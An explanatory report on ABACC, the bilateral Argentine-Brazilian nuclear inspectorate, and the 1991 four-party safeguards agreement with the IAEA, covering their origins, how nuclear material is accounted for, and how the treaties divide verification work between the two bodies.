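# ABACC and the Four-Party Safeguards Agreement: Two Verifiers for Two Former Rivals

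## What ABACC and the four-party agreement are

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) is an inspectorate that Argentina and Brazil created in 1991 to check that neither country diverts nuclear material to weapons. The two countries are its only members, and its headquarters is in Rio de Janeiro. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the worldwide inspectorate in Vienna, checks the same plants for the same purpose under a safeguards agreement that Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed in December 1991. People in the field call it the Quadripartite Agreement. Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring that would show whether nuclear material had left peaceful use.

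ABACC and the IAEA therefore both inspect Brazilian fuel plants, and the inspectors ABACC sends are Argentine. Two bodies that check compliance with the same obligations should be harder to fool than one. How much harder depends on how independent they are of each other, and people use "independent" to mean several different things.

### Who does what

Argentina and Brazil share one set of rules for nuclear material, the Common System of Accounting and Control (SCCC, from here on the Common System). Under it, each plant operator keeps records of the material it holds and reports every change to its own national authority. *Regional Arrangements* (Marzo 2004), written when Marco Marzo was ABACC's senior officer for planning and evaluation, explains that the national authority reports changes in stock to ABACC in Rio within twenty days of the end of the month. ABACC then sends the reports to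 the IAEA in Vienna, whose inspectors use them as their starting point.

ABACC is small. Each government appoints two members of a four-member Commission, which supervises a Secretariat that plans the inspections and evaluates the results. ABACC calls up inspectors as needed from lists that the two governments propose, rather than keeping a standing corps. Most of the listed inspectors work for a national safeguards authority or another official nuclear body. Argentines inspect in Brazil and Brazilians inspect in Argentina, and they return to their regular jobs between missions.

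The IAEA verifies the findings of the Common System. The Centre for International Law's text of the *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) requires it to do this partly through "independent measurements and observations". If ABACC's Commission concludes that one country has broken its commitments, it informs the two governments. However, a finding of non-compliance by the IAEA would go to the United Nations Security Council, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research organisation.

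### From 1980 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Argentina and Brazil signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, after settling a dispute over the use of shared rivers. The agreement started an exchange of information between the two countries' nuclear programmes, so ABACC traces its origins to it. It covered subjects such as radioisotopes and radiation protection but included no inspection rights.

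Five years later, on 30 November 1985, Presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil took the matter up at Iguazú, on their common border, and signed a joint declaration on nuclear policy. Their governments had it circulated at the UN General Assembly in the *Letter dated 22 January 1986 from the Permanent Representatives* (1986). According to Nuclear Engineering International's list of accords, the declaration's practical result was a joint working group. A Brazilian delegation then visited Argentina's gas diffusion plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and an Argentine delegation visited Brazil's centrifuge plant at Aramar in 1988. Both plants enrich uranium, so each delegation saw the kind of plant its country had most reason to worry about.

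Mandatory inspection dates from 28 November 1990, when two new presidents, Fernando Collor of Brazil and Carlos Menem of Argentina, issued a declaration on common nuclear policy at Foz do Iguaçu, on the Brazilian side of the border. Burns sent an English translation to the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission the following week (*Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina*, 1990). The presidents approved the Common System for all nuclear activities in both countries. As first steps, the two sides had 45 days to exchange lists of all their nuclear facilities and declarations of their opening stocks, and to inspect each other's central registers. The presidents also committed to negotiating a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

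The foreign ministers of Argentina and Brazil signed the Bilateral Agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991 (IAEA, *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991). It created ABACC and put the Common System into treaty form. Both countries also renounced nuclear weapons and all other nuclear explosive devices, reasoning that nobody can tell a peaceful nuclear explosive from a military one. The Bilateral Agreement entered into force on 12 December 1991. The four parties signed the Quadripartite Agreement in Vienna the next day, but it took effect only on 4 March 1994, after both congresses had ratified it.

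ABACC's Secretariat began work in July 1992 and received both countries' opening inventories that September. For more than a year and a half, it was the only inspectorate with a mandate to cover all nuclear activities in both countries, because the IAEA was still working there under older, narrower agreements. The IAEA later built its own verification on the two countries' existing system.

Argentina later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1995, and Brazil followed in 1998. Under the NPT, every member except five recognised nuclear powers gives up nuclear weapons. The treaty also requires a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA's *Agreement of 13 December 1991 Between the Republic of Argentina* (2000) reproduces an exchange of letters, in force since 20 September 1999, confirming that the existing Quadripartite Agreement meets Brazil's duties under both the NPT and the Treaty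 of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. Under the letters, the agreement stays in force for Brazil as long as Brazil is party to the NPT, the Treaty of Tlatelolco or the Bilateral Agreement. If Brazil and Argentina ended the Bilateral Agreement, Brazil would still have to accept IAEA safeguards while it remained in either of the other two treaties.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

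Nuclear accounting works much like stocktaking in a warehouse. Take an invented plant that makes reactor fuel. All the figures are kilograms of uranium, over one year:

| Entry | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, as measured | 1,000 |
| Receipts | + 400 |
| Shipments | − 500 |
| Expected closing stock | 900 |
| Closing stock, as measured | 898 |
| Material unaccounted for | 2 |

In the notation of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, material unaccounted for is MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE, where PB is the beginning physical stock, X is the sum of all increases, Y is the sum of all decreases, and PE is the ending physical stock. Here, MUF is (1,000 + 400 − 500) − 898 = 2.

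A 2 kg shortfall probably doesn't mean that somebody has stolen material. A plant that handles powder, liquid or gas can't measure its stock perfectly, and some material sticks to pipes and filters, so a small difference in either direction between the records and the measured stock is normal. For a uranium fuel plant, the IAEA expects this difference to have a standard deviation of 0.3 percent, or about 3 kg on a stock of 1,000 kg. The missing 2 kg are well within that. A power reactor's fuel comes in assemblies that an inspector can count, so the difference there should be exactly zero, and anything else calls for an investigation.

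Inspectors need a measure of how much nuclear material matters, because the same percentage error can be harmless in one place and serious in another. They use the significant quantity, the approximate amount at which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. The IAEA's figures allow for manufacturing losses and are not critical masses. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal weapon components, assuming the state has already built and tested the necessary facilities.

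| Material | Significant quantity | Time to weapon components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from a pure compound; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 percent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Suppose the invented plant handles uranium enriched to 4 percent. One significant quantity is then 1,875 kg of that uranium (75 ÷ 0.04), more than the plant ever holds. The missing 2 kg contain 80 grams of uranium-235, about a thousandth of a significant quantity.

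Suppose a plant extracts plutonium from spent fuel and handles 800 kg of it a year. Its expected measurement error is 1 percent, or 8 kg, which is a significant quantity of plutonium. Someone could remove enough for a weapon and leave a gap in the books no larger than ordinary measurement error. The IAEA lists this as a known method of concealment, called "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for).

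Another weakness of accounting is that it describes the plant only on the days when somebody measures. Between measurements, inspectors rely on containment and surveillance. A document from GE Vernova, an American energy company, reproduces the IAEA's definition of containment as structural features, such as the walls of a storage room or a transport flask, that keep anyone from reaching or moving material undetected. Seals and cameras cover the openings. If an inspector counts 40 fuel assemblies in January, seals the store and finds the seal intact in June, the January count still holds, but if the seal is broken, the inspector has to count again.

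All of this works on declared material, which the state has reported and placed under safeguards. Undeclared material is what the state had a duty to report and did not. In any country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, such as the Quadripartite Agreement, the IAEA tries to detect three things: the diversion of declared material, the undeclared production or processing of material at a declared plant, and undeclared material or activity anywhere else in the country. Stocktaking works well for the first but is nearly useless for the last, because an undeclared site has no books to check. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives the IAEA wider access to search for undeclared material and activity, and outsiders have long argued with Argentina and Brazil about whether the two countries should accept one.

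### Why enrichment plants matter most

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The most common type of reactor needs a few percent, and weapon designers want around 90. An enrichment plant raises the share, and no physical barrier separates enrichment for reactors from enrichment for weapons. Enriching a given amount of natural uranium to 4 percent takes about two thirds of the effort needed to enrich the same amount to 90 percent, according to the standard formula for separative work with waste at 0.3 percent. A state with a large stock of ordinary reactor fuel and a working enrichment plant has therefore already done most of the enrichment work needed for weapons.

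The table of significant quantities shows the same thing in units of time. Low-enriched uranium is three to twelve months away from a weapon component, while a pure, highly enriched uranium compound is one to three weeks away. Enrichment plants can turn the first material into the second, much as reprocessing plants separate plutonium from spent fuel. Reactors and fuel factories can't enrich uranium.

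These plants are awkward to inspect because an operator can misuse them without any declared material going missing. The operator could enrich undeclared uranium at night and remove the product, leaving declared stocks exactly as the books describe them. An inspector who only weighs cylinders would find nothing wrong. To catch this misuse, someone has to watch how the operator runs the machines, but the centrifuge hall also contains technical secrets that the operator wants to keep.

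Only four of the 76 facilities and other locations that Marzo counted under the Common System in 2004 were enrichment facilities, three in Brazil and one in Argentina. The Quadripartite Agreement directs effort towards the stages of the fuel cycle that yield weapon-usable material, so those four matter far more than their number suggests. If the two inspectorates shared a blind spot at an enrichment plant, the arrangement would be weak where verification matters most, even if they were independent at every research reactor and fuel store.

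### Four ways of being independent

ABACC describes the Common System as "robust and independent" and says its inspectors reach "independent technical conclusions". The principles for carrying out the Quadripartite Agreement, as NTI lists them, also require ABACC and the IAEA to draw independent conclusions, but they require the two to work together as much as possible and avoid unnecessary duplication. The word "independent" has at least four senses here, so it can't settle by itself whether these requirements are compatible.

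Institutional separation is the easiest to establish. ABACC and the IAEA have different governing bodies, staff and budgets, and neither can give the other orders. This matters because an ABACC official in Rio can't suppress an IAEA finding in Vienna. But it guarantees fairly little, because two formally separate institutions can still depend on each other for all their information.

Separate information is a harder test. If the invented fuel plant had really received 450 kg during the year, recorded 400 and hidden the other 50 off site, the expected closing stock would still be 900 kg, the measured stock would still be 898, and the books would still show 2 kg missing. ABACC would find those books in order, and so would the IAEA if it had nothing else to check. A second check of false books adds nothing unless the checker also has another source, such as the supplier's shipping papers, which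 would show 450 kg.

Sharing instruments and methods can also lead both inspectorates to make the same mistake. If they weigh a cylinder on the same badly calibrated scale, they will agree and both be wrong. A shared camera that points the wrong way, or a shared sampling plan that leaves out one corner of the plant, would cause the same problem. Sharing saves money and spares the operator a second interruption, and a good shared instrument may well beat two poor ones, but it makes agreement between the two bodies weaker evidence that their findings are correct. One shared method is a system for auditing plant accounts, which ABACC developed in 2004, according to its own chronology, and the IAEA adopted for joint audits.

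The last sense is separate interests, that is, whether either verifier would prefer to find nothing. Argentina and Brazil fund ABACC equally, and each pays the salaries of the inspectors it lends. An Argentine inspector in a Brazilian plant has a good reason to look hard, because a Brazilian weapon would threaten Argentina before anyone else. But the two governments also want to persuade the rest of the world that both programmes are clean, which might weaken that incentive. The IAEA answers to a board drawn from many countries, so it has different motives and pressures. Whether ABACC's mix of motives makes its inspections better or worse than the IAEA's is an empirical question that organisational structure can't settle.

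An arrangement can pass one of these four tests and fail another, so the treaty texts, the inspection record and the disputes over access all need to be checked against each test.

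## Why Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear plants to each other

From 1987 the presidents of Argentina and Brazil visited each other's enrichment plants with technical advisers. The plants were under no international safeguards, and no treaty gave either country the right to inspect the other's until 1991. Their reasons for opening the plants affect how much we can conclude from ABACC's record. If each country feared that the other had a nuclear weapons programme, mutual inspection began as a way to detect cheating. If neither did, it may have served mainly to reassure other countries, and we can learn less from its success about how such a system would cope with a government that was cheating.

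### Who gave the evidence

Most of the evidence about motives comes from people who took part. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) contains the transcript of the most thorough attempt to question them, a three-day meeting in Rio de Janeiro in March 2012. Seven former officials attended, three Argentines and four Brazilians. Six had been diplomats, and the seventh, Roberto Ornstein, was a retired naval captain who had run international affairs at Argentina's atomic energy commission.

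The method is called critical oral history. The researchers interviewed officials beforehand, gave everybody about 200 pages of documents, many newly declassified, and then questioned the group together. Witnesses therefore had to face both the documents and colleagues who might remember things differently.

The editors admit that the witnesses tended to make the cooperation sound smoother than the documents show. The witnesses also had a motive to do so, since both governments cite their arrangement as a success to fend off more intrusive international demands. The scientists and officers who ran Brazil's secret programme did not attend. Even Ornstein, a childhood friend of the Argentine commission's president, Carlos Castro Madero, learned of Argentina's secret enrichment plant only when Castro Madero decided that he needed to know. Such witnesses can report what the two governments told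 each other and how the foreign ministries reacted, but their assurance that nobody was working on a bomb is much weaker evidence.

Carasales (1995), in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*, gives an earlier account from the inside. Julio Carasales, an Argentine ambassador, relied more on his own experience and long talks with colleagues than on published material. Part of his article came out of a joint project with two academics, John Redick of the University of Virginia and Paulo Wrobel of the Catholic university in Rio, so agreement among the three shouldn't count as independent confirmation. They do differ in emphasis. Mallea and colleagues, in their survey of the literature, place Carasales and Wrobel among those who stress a shared hostility to American policy, and Redick among those who stress the simultaneous turn to democracy and open markets.

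### Two secret programmes

American policy was a major reason Argentina and Brazil both started enriching uranium in secret. According to Ornstein, Argentina decided to build its plant at Pilcaniyeu after the Carter administration refused to supply enriched uranium for a research reactor in Argentina and another it was building in Peru. Brazil had signed a large nuclear agreement with West Germany in 1975, but in 1978 the United States persuaded the Germans to withhold the enrichment and reprocessing technology.

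Brazil responded in 1979 by starting a programme outside international safeguards, later called the parallel programme. The army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories, staff and budgets. The core funding came from uranium sales to Iraq. Brazil also bought small amounts of highly enriched uranium from China. The navy worked with a civilian institute in São Paulo on gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, who handled nuclear affairs at Brazil's National Security Council, recalled that one of the early machines exploded and that staff then tested the others from behind sandbags. By late 1983, eight centrifuges were running.

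Both countries also misled American visitors. When satellite photographs made Washington suspicious of Pilcaniyeu, the Argentines camouflaged the plant and gave the US embassy's nuclear attaché a false tour. Brazilian officials showed the American negotiator Richard Kennedy two German centrifuges from the Second World War that they had repaired but that had never enriched anything. Castro Neves overheard Kennedy remark that the Brazilians would need decades to get anywhere. The presidents' tours were guided too, so they also showed visitors what the hosts wanted them to see.

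### From advance notice to inspection

Argentina announced on 18 November 1983 that it could enrich uranium. Its outgoing military president, Reynaldo Bignone, had written to President João Figueiredo of Brazil beforehand, and Brazil heard the news before the United States did. The news still caused alarm, and the letter soon reached the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*, which reported on its front page that Argentina could now build a nuclear weapon.

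The Brazilian government checked for itself. A diplomat at its embassy in Buenos Aires studied the electricity supply around Pilcaniyeu and concluded that there was too little power to enrich uranium on any significant scale. Argentina was using gaseous diffusion, an old method that pumps uranium gas through membranes and needs a lot of electricity. This small act of verification was better than the letter because it didn't depend on Argentina telling the truth. Brazil's nuclear establishment nevertheless redoubled its efforts to catch up.

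For the next few years, proposals from the foreign ministries stalled on the Brazilian side. In 1984 a Brazilian diplomat informally suggested that both countries renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina agreed, but Brazil's foreign ministry found no support elsewhere in the government and had to withdraw the idea. In March 1985 Raúl Alfonsín, Argentina's new civilian president, proposed mutual safeguards. José Sarney's government in Brazil rejected this and accepted only a working group. Suspicion also remained. A month before the two presidents first met, in November 1985, Brazilian military aircraft twice left their route to fly over Pilcaniyeu.

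At that meeting Alfonsín asked to see Itaipu, the Brazilian-Paraguayan dam on the Paraná River that Argentina had opposed for more than a decade. He then invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, and the exchange of visits followed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 1987 | Sarney visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu |
| 1987 | Sarney sent an envoy to tell Alfonsín that Brazil could enrich uranium, then announced it publicly |
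| April 1988 | Alfonsín visited Brazil's enrichment plant at Iperó, the site also known as Aramar |
| November 1988 | Sarney visited Argentina's reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires |
| November 1990 | Presidents Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor committed both countries to a common system of accounting and control |

The dates of the visits come from the introduction to the oral history. Another chapter of the same book places Alfonsín's visit at Resende, a different Brazilian site, in 1986. The 1988 date is more likely, because in 1986 Brazil had not yet admitted that it could enrich uranium, and Carasales also names Iperó as the site.

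Sarney opened Iperó against the advice of Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, who correctly feared that one visit would create pressure for more. But the visits fell far short of inspections. Carasales points out that until 1989 none of the documents the two countries signed contained the words "inspection", "control" or "safeguarding". An engineer on a tour can judge how big a plant is, and Castro Neves said that the small size of Ezeiza had reassured Brazilian technicians who went there after Argentina announced the project in 1978. But visitors on a tour don't measure the stock of nuclear material or learn whether there is a second plant somewhere else.

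By 1990, according to Carasales, officials in both countries had concluded that visits and declarations would never satisfy foreign governments. Mutual inspection was the obvious next step, but for either country to accept inspectors only from its former rival "was too much", in his phrase. A joint agency was easier to accept, even though the people it sends into Brazilian plants are Argentines. But it would not be enough for outsiders, who could not know whether its inspections were superficial, or even a cover for collusion between the two countries against a third. On his account, the IAEA became involved mainly to reassure other countries.

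### How far they were nuclear rivals

Nobody disputes that Argentina and Brazil were political rivals. Stuenkel (2015), in *How Brazil and Argentina overcame their nuclear rivalry*, calls their rivalry the dominant dynamic in South America for most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Each country's armed forces had plans for war against the other, and Brazil's officers trained on the assumption that Argentina was their most likely enemy. Some Argentines seriously worried that Brazil could open the floodgates of the Itaipu dam as a "water bomb".

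The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012), the organisers' report on the Rio meeting, nevertheless concludes that this political rivalry never became a nuclear one. A good deal of evidence supports that conclusion. Americas Quarterly (2015) reports that the documents reviewed at the meeting showed neither country anywhere near a full weapons programme, and that foreign intelligence agencies had overestimated both. Argentina's spent reactor fuel, the obvious source of plutonium for Ezeiza, was under IAEA safeguards, and Argentina couldn't reprocess it without German or Canadian consent. Officials from both countries had also said at a workshop in October 1998 that their security concerns about each other had never been overriding, according to Doyle's *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil*, a summary of the workshop written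 for Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

There is evidence on the other side. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, found that some members of Brazil's armed forces favoured a weapons programme some day, although they never prevailed. The navy, which won the struggle for control of the nuclear programme, argued against a bomb and wanted submarine reactors instead. Some Argentine officers discussed using nuclear weapons after losing the Falklands war in 1982, but they were thinking of Britain, not Brazil. Oscar Camilión, a former Argentine foreign minister, thought some people involved in his country's nuclear policy had probably seen the technology as a possible counterweight to Brazil's larger population.

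The most awkward evidence concerns two deep shafts at Serra do Cachimbo, in northern Brazil. In August 1986 *Folha de São Paulo* revealed their existence and reported that the air force had drilled them for nuclear tests. Brazil sent Argentina an unsigned note saying they were for nuclear waste. Adolfo Saracho, who was in charge of nuclear affairs at Argentina's foreign ministry, said relations were so good at the time that his government asked for nothing more. Ornstein remembered "some bewilderment" and guessed that one of the armed forces had taken an early step on its own initiative. But at a 1996 workshop in Israel, which also brought together officials from the two countries, no one challenged the claim that Cachimbo had caused serious concern on both sides.

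The two sets of recollections can't both be right about how worried people were. Documents support the Rio version, but it comes from witnesses whom the editors suspected of playing down past tensions. Even the Rio witnesses disagreed about Ezeiza. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, who had advised Brazil's foreign minister, called its announcement in 1978 perhaps the moment of greatest anxiety in the relationship. Castro Neves said the anxiety passed quickly, and Camilión, then Argentina's ambassador in Brasília, had never heard a senior Brazilian diplomat mention the subject.

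Argentina and Brazil were rivals in politics, prestige and technology. Each raced to match the other's nuclear achievements and had doubts about what the other might do later, but there is no good evidence that either was building a bomb because it feared the other's. This made them much easier to reconcile than two countries that already had nuclear weapons, or that each believed the other was about to get them.

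In Rio, the moderator asked the Argentines why they had proposed mutual inspections if nobody was worried about Brazil. Ornstein answered that the 1980 cooperation agreement had produced nothing concrete, and that "one thing is to speculate and another is to see reality." Earlier in the meeting, he had given another reason: Castro Madero wanted cooperation in 1980 because he expected American pressure to grow and thought that two neighbours who visibly trusted each other would be harder to accuse. So more than a decade before the IAEA signed the Four-Party Agreement, cooperation was already meant partly to reassure other countries.

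### Which explanation fits which step

The opening took more than ten years, and no single cause explains all of it, though scholars have tended to argue for one main cause.

The opening began under military rule. Two generals, Figueiredo and Jorge Videla of Argentina, signed the 1980 agreement, and Argentina's military government gave Brazil advance notice in 1983. Civilian rule explains the next stage better, because it weakened the people who wanted to keep the plants secret. Argentina's armed forces had lost a war and were discredited. Alfonsín's foreign ministry took over nuclear policy in early 1984, after years of mostly endorsing the atomic energy commission's decisions. A government inquiry spent about three months reviewing the commission's work and did not find a weapons programme. This explanation fits Brazil less neatly, because Sarney had come to office unelected and still needed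 the army's consent to govern. Mallea and colleagues argue that he used the nuclear visits partly to assert his authority over the military.

Shared resistance to outside pressure better explains the early years. Both governments rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain that let a few countries keep the bomb and put everybody else under inspection. Both also suffered under the American Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which cut off supplies to countries that refused safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Americas Quarterly concludes that they found this more threatening than each other's programmes. However, they had already jointly opposed restrictions on their nuclear development in 1967, and this common grievance didn't produce a nuclear cooperation agreement while they were quarrelling over the river. Four attempts to draft one failed between 1967 and 1979.

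The bilateral system grew partly out of an American suggestion. In August 1977 Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, travelled to Buenos Aires and Brasília to suggest that the two countries inspect each other outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil's foreign ministry dismissed the plan immediately, but the Argentines liked it and kept returning to it. American diplomats later encouraged it, and the US government helped pay for joint training in nuclear accounting. This American involvement weakens the view that Argentina and Brazil built the system simply to keep the Americans out.

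Economic integration came too late to be the original cause. Trade between the two countries was modest when the nuclear talks began, and they signed their integration act only in July 1986. Lack of money probably mattered more than trade. Both economies were in trouble, and ending the competition removed one of the standard excuses for nuclear spending. Joint business disappointed almost from the start. Of four deals under the 1980 agreement, two went well: Argentina lent Brazil uranium, and a Brazilian company made part of the pressure vessel for an Argentine reactor. A sale of uranium-processing technology collapsed because the technology didn't suit Brazilian ore, and a plan to supply fuel tubes failed because nobody had consulted the Brazilian company that ran the reactor.

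As an explanation, fear of an arms race fits Alfonsín best. He understood that the two countries could drift into one and that the cost would wreck his plans for restoring democracy. He was worried more about what might happen in the future than about what Brazil was doing at the time.

According to Carasales, the two governments went beyond visits and accepted binding inspection because the visits had failed to remove foreign doubts and the new presidents cared about removing them. Menem had decided to align Argentina closely with the United States and knew that Washington would welcome inspections. Carasales denies that American pressure was decisive but concedes that it made some difficult steps easier.

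### What was necessary and what only helped

Three conditions stand out because of what happened while each was missing, although one case can't prove that any of them was necessary.

The first condition was that the two countries settle their main quarrel, a river dispute. Ernesto Geisel, Brazil's president until March 1979, wanted it resolved before anything else. Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settled it that October, and the nuclear agreement followed seven months later. Governments also had to be able to overrule their own nuclear establishments. Brazil's foreign ministry couldn't do so in 1984 and had to withdraw its own proposal, but Sarney could by 1988, when he let Alfonsín into Iperó. Until 1990 the two governments mostly wanted each other's confidence. To accept inspections rather than just visits, they had to want outsiders' confidence enough to grant access in return.

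Two other conditions held throughout, so we can't tell from the history what would have happened without them. Neither country had a weapons programme advanced enough for visitors to expose, and both resented the same treaty and the same American policy. The first condition was probably indispensable, because a government with a bomb project to hide has little reason to open its plants to a neighbour. It is harder to judge whether the shared resentment was also necessary.

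Elections, trade and personal friendship helped, but they were not necessary. Cooperation began under generals and before the trade agreements, and it sped up under Menem and Collor, after the two presidents who had built personal trust had left office. It is less clear whether technical parity was necessary. Rubens Ricupero, the envoy who carried Brazil's news to Alfonsín in 1987, said that it was "as if we had tied the game", and that Brazil's nuclear establishment became easier to persuade once nobody was ahead. The timing supports him on Brazil, which refused mutual safeguards in 1985, when it was behind, and accepted them in 1990. But Argentina had offered them while it was still ahead.

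## What the treaties require of each inspectorate

In 1991 Argentina and Brazil signed two treaties that set out how far they would open their plants to each other and to the IAEA. The Bilateral Agreement specifies who controls ABACC. The Quadripartite Agreement gives the IAEA its powers and divides the work between the two inspectorates. The Centre for International Law's text of it has 98 articles, plus a Protocol of 19 more. The treaties are good evidence of what the negotiators were willing to sign and what each party can insist on later, but not of whether inspectors use their powers in practice.

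### Who controls ABACC

ABACC's four-member Commission approves the general procedures, appoints the Secretariat's professional staff and compiles the list of inspectors from the two governments' nominations. An Argentine and a Brazilian alternate as Secretary each year.

The Bilateral Agreement obliges the Secretariat to send each country's inspectors to the other's plants. On a mission they answer only to the Secretariat, even though their home institutions pay them.

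This cross-inspection rule is the treaty's main protection against an inspector who is reluctant to find a problem. A Brazilian who discovered that uranium was missing from a Brazilian plant might have to report a former colleague or his own employer, while an Argentine would have no such ties. But the rule covers only the inspectors. The Secretariat staff who evaluate their findings and the members of the Commission come from both countries. ABACC also lists formal agreements with nuclear bodies in both countries, including cooperation protocols with Argentina's atomic energy commission (1994) and its nuclear regulator (1996), and an arrangement with Brazil's nuclear energy commission that the two renewed in 2004.

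If an inspection finds a discrepancy in a country's records, the Secretariat must tell the Commission immediately. The Commission then raises the discrepancy with that country, which must correct it. But the two countries have equal numbers on the Commission, so a majority for declaring a breach needs at least one member appointed by the accused government. The Commission could therefore fail to declare a breach even if an inspector had reported a real violation.

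The other government can act without waiting for the Commission, which makes this less of a weakness than it looks. Its appointees sit on the Commission and will have seen the evidence. If one country seriously breaches the Bilateral Agreement, the other may suspend or terminate it, and must then notify the Secretaries-General of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The penalty is this response and the publicity it brings, since the treaty provides no fine or tribunal.

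Under Article 26, the Quadripartite Agreement lasts only as long as Argentina and Brazil remain parties to the Bilateral Agreement. If Argentina had caught Brazil cheating in 1995 and terminated the Bilateral Agreement in protest, it would also have ended the IAEA's right to inspect everything in Brazil, just when that right was most needed. Only the older, narrower IAEA agreements, which the Quadripartite Agreement had suspended, would have remained. The exchange of letters that took effect in 1999 closed this gap for Brazil. In 1997, the IAEA had published an exchange with Argentina about the same two treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

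### How reports travel from a plant to Vienna

The IAEA receives most of its paperwork on the two countries through ABACC. The unit of account is the material balance area, a plant or part of a plant where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is there. The operator keeps each area's records for at least five years. The figures then move as follows, with the twenty-day deadline taken from Marzo's account of the Common System and the later deadlines from the Quadripartite Agreement.

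| From | To | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | National authority | Changes in stock | No deadline in the Quadripartite Agreement |
| National authority | ABACC | Changes in stock | Within 20 days of the end of the month |
| ABACC | IAEA | Changes in stock | Within 30 days of the end of the month |
| ABACC | IAEA | Full balance after a stocktaking, including material unaccounted for | Within 30 days of the stocktaking |
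| IAEA | ABACC | The stock that the IAEA's own books show for each area | Twice a year |

ABACC therefore has about ten days with the monthly figures before it must send them on. Articles 7 to 9 of the Protocol require it to keep central accounts, and to check and analyse what the states have sent before it produces its reports for the IAEA. The IAEA probably gets cleaner data this way than it would from two national offices, but every figure has already passed through ABACC, whose findings the IAEA is supposed to verify. The IAEA builds the statements it sends back twice a year from ABACC's reports, so if they match ABACC's accounts, that shows only that no report was lost or miscopied.

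Descriptions of the plants also reach the IAEA through ABACC, which collects them on the IAEA's own questionnaire. They cover the layout, capacity, flow of material and how the operator measures it. Article 7 limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs for its job. One small exception to this route is uranium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. A country that imports or exports such material for nuclear use informs the IAEA directly.

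The IAEA can send inspectors to the plant to check the reports against the operator's records. This comparison would expose a figure that someone in the national authority or ABACC had altered before it reached the IAEA. It wouldn't expose a false entry in the operator's own records, such as the 400 kg that the invented fuel plant recorded when it received 450 kg.

The IAEA has one source of information that ABACC lacks. It applies safeguards in most other countries, so if the 450 kg had come from a foreign supplier under IAEA safeguards, the IAEA could compare the supplier's figure with the buyer's. Article 79 lists such international trade among the factors the IAEA should consider when deciding how much to inspect. The IAEA loses this advantage when one Brazilian plant supplies another, because ABACC then passes on both figures.

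Under Article 66, ABACC must also make a special report without delay if it has reason to believe that more material may be missing than the agreed limit allows, or if a change in containment has made it possible to remove material. ABACC therefore can't lawfully delay reporting a serious suspicion until its Commission agrees on how to describe it.

### What the IAEA can do for itself

Article 2 requires independent measurements, and Articles 72 and 73 give the IAEA the powers it needs to make them. Its inspectors may measure all nuclear material covered by the agreement. They may watch the operator take samples, obtain duplicates, check the calibration of the instruments and bring their own equipment. They can also test the operator's laboratory by having the plant analyse a standard sample whose composition the IAEA knows. The IAEA pays for any extra measurements it requests, so the plant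 can't object to the expense, although the IAEA's budget may limit how often it asks.

The treaty itself allows an inspector to bring a detector for the day. But to leave a camera or seal in place, the IAEA needs a provision in the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed rules for each plant that it negotiates with ABACC and the state concerned.

Article 31 of the treaty also requires the IAEA's technical conclusion to state, for each material balance area, how much material is unaccounted for over a given period and how accurate that figure is. This is narrower than a judgement that a country has no weapons programme, because undeclared sites lie outside these areas.

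#### Surprise visits

The IAEA gives 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent. At most other plants it gives a week's notice, which leaves the operator ample time to prepare. The notice names the inspectors and the areas they will visit.

Article 82 therefore allows the IAEA to carry out some of its routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. It must take account of the plant's operating programme and, where practicable, tell ABACC and the state the general periods in which it expects to inspect. But Article 11 of the Protocol extends coordination with ABACC to these visits "to the extent feasible". Closer coordination means that more people at ABACC, which belongs to the two governments, know about a surprise visit before it happens.

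#### Special inspections and the Board

Routine inspectors have access only to the strategic points listed in the Subsidiary Arrangements and to the records. For wider access, the IAEA needs a special inspection, which Article 71 allows if the IAEA itself judges that the information from ABACC, including its explanations, isn't good enough for the IAEA to do its job.

After consulting ABACC and the state, the IAEA may add inspections at places it can already visit. To get access to new places or new information, it needs their agreement under Article 75. If they refuse, the IAEA can take the matter to arbitration or to its Board of Governors, the committee of member states that oversees it. In urgent cases the Board can call on the state or ABACC to act without delay, even during arbitration. This procedure is the agreement's main route to an undeclared site, and it is slow unless the Board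 treats the case as urgent.

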